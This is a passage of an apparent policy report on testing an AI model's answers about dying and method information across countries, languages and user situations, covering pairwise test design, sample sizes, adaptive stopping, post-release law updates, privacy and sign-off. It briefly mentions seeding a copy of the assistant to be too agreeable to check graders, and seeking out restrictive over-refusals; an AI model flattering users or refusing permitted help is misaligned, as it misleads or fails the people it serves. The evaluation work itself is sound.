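Testers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of factors instead of every full combination. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes research which found that one or two factors cause most software failures. With 72 well-chosen cells, testers can include every pairing of country with language, country with situation, and language with situation. The reduction grows as they add factors. Adding four types of product and three age groups would turn 360 cells into 4,320, but about 72 could still cover every pair. However, the research covered ordinary software. An assistant might fail only when three factors combine, such as when a depressed user asks about Belgium in Japanese, and testing pairs could miss that failure.

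Another way is to test every cell lightly and the most dangerous ones heavily.

| Design | Cells | Runs per cell | Total runs | What no failures would show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 360 | 300 | 108,000 | Each cell is below about 1% |
| Every pair | 72 | 300 | 21,600 | Each tested cell is below about 1%; the other 288 remain untested |
| Light sweep | 360 | 10 | 3,600 | The average is below about 0.08%, but any one cell could be as high as 26% |
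| High-risk cells | 20 | 300 | 6,000 | Each of the 20 is below about 1% |

The light sweep and the high-risk cells together seem the best starting point, at 9,600 runs, or about 9% of the full grid. The sweep is good at finding gross errors because a cell that fails a quarter of the time has about a 94% chance of showing at least one failure in ten runs. The rule on method information is the same everywhere, so testers can reasonably combine all 3,600 sweep runs to check it. A failure rate of 1% would be far too high for that rule. The 20 heavily tested cells should include teenagers, psychiatric illness and places whose law has just changed.

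Testers can then use the results to decide what to test next and when to stop. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found on maths problems that when failures cluster in a few kinds of input, testers can measure rare failures more efficiently by sampling those inputs more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute presents software that stops testing a cell once its estimate is precise enough. The software also draws on results from related cells, so good results in eleven countries make a small sample with no failures from the twelfth more convincing. In nine trial settings, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs and barely changed the scores.

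Pilditch's software has an extra safeguard for events that happen less than 1% of the time, because stopping early could miss them. Testers should therefore set it to count failures rather than successes. Otherwise, the safeguard won't start when failures are rare. Sharing information between cells can also hide one bad cell. For example, Canada's results in March 2027 might look fine alongside those of eleven other countries while the assistant is still describing the previous month's law.

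Finding out whether a new version fails less often than the old one takes more runs than setting an upper limit on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur also recommends trying the test on a model known to have the fault. For example, the company could instruct a copy of its assistant to be too agreeable. If the graders don't catch this, a clean result for the real assistant is only weak evidence that it doesn't have the fault. However many clean runs there are, they are also weak evidence of how the assistant will answer real users unless the prompts resemble what those users write.

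### After release

Someone has to be responsible for keeping the summary of each place's law current and watching for changes, including those expected in Canada in March 2027 and in Victoria in April 2027. When a law changes, that person should update the summary and rerun the tests for that country without waiting for the next model, since six languages, five situations and ten runs of each come to only 300 runs.

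Incident reviews tend to find permissive errors because a grieving family may sue, while a patient who gets a useless answer usually closes the app. The company therefore has to look for restrictive errors, for example by asking hospices and patient groups what their members have seen, and by putting a "this didn't answer my question" button under replies about dying. Each review should record which part of the product failed.

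These reviews involve some of the most private messages people write. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that users often can't tell how long a company keeps such disclosures or whether it trains on them. The company could keep counts of flags and delete the text quickly unless a user agrees to share it, for example through a feedback button like Anthropic's. It should not use these conversations for advertising, and it should limit which staff can open them. Participants in the workshop also suggested that a trusted third party, rather than any one company, could hold sensitive conversations for researchers.

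Finally, the policy should name the people responsible for it. A lawyer signs the summary for each place, a palliative care doctor and a psychiatrist sign the worked cases, and one executive signs and is accountable for the whole policy. The workshop participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their systems against their own rubrics, so at least one of the clinicians should work outside the company. If that clinician objects to a release, the executive can overrule the objection only by giving written reasons that the next reviewer can read.
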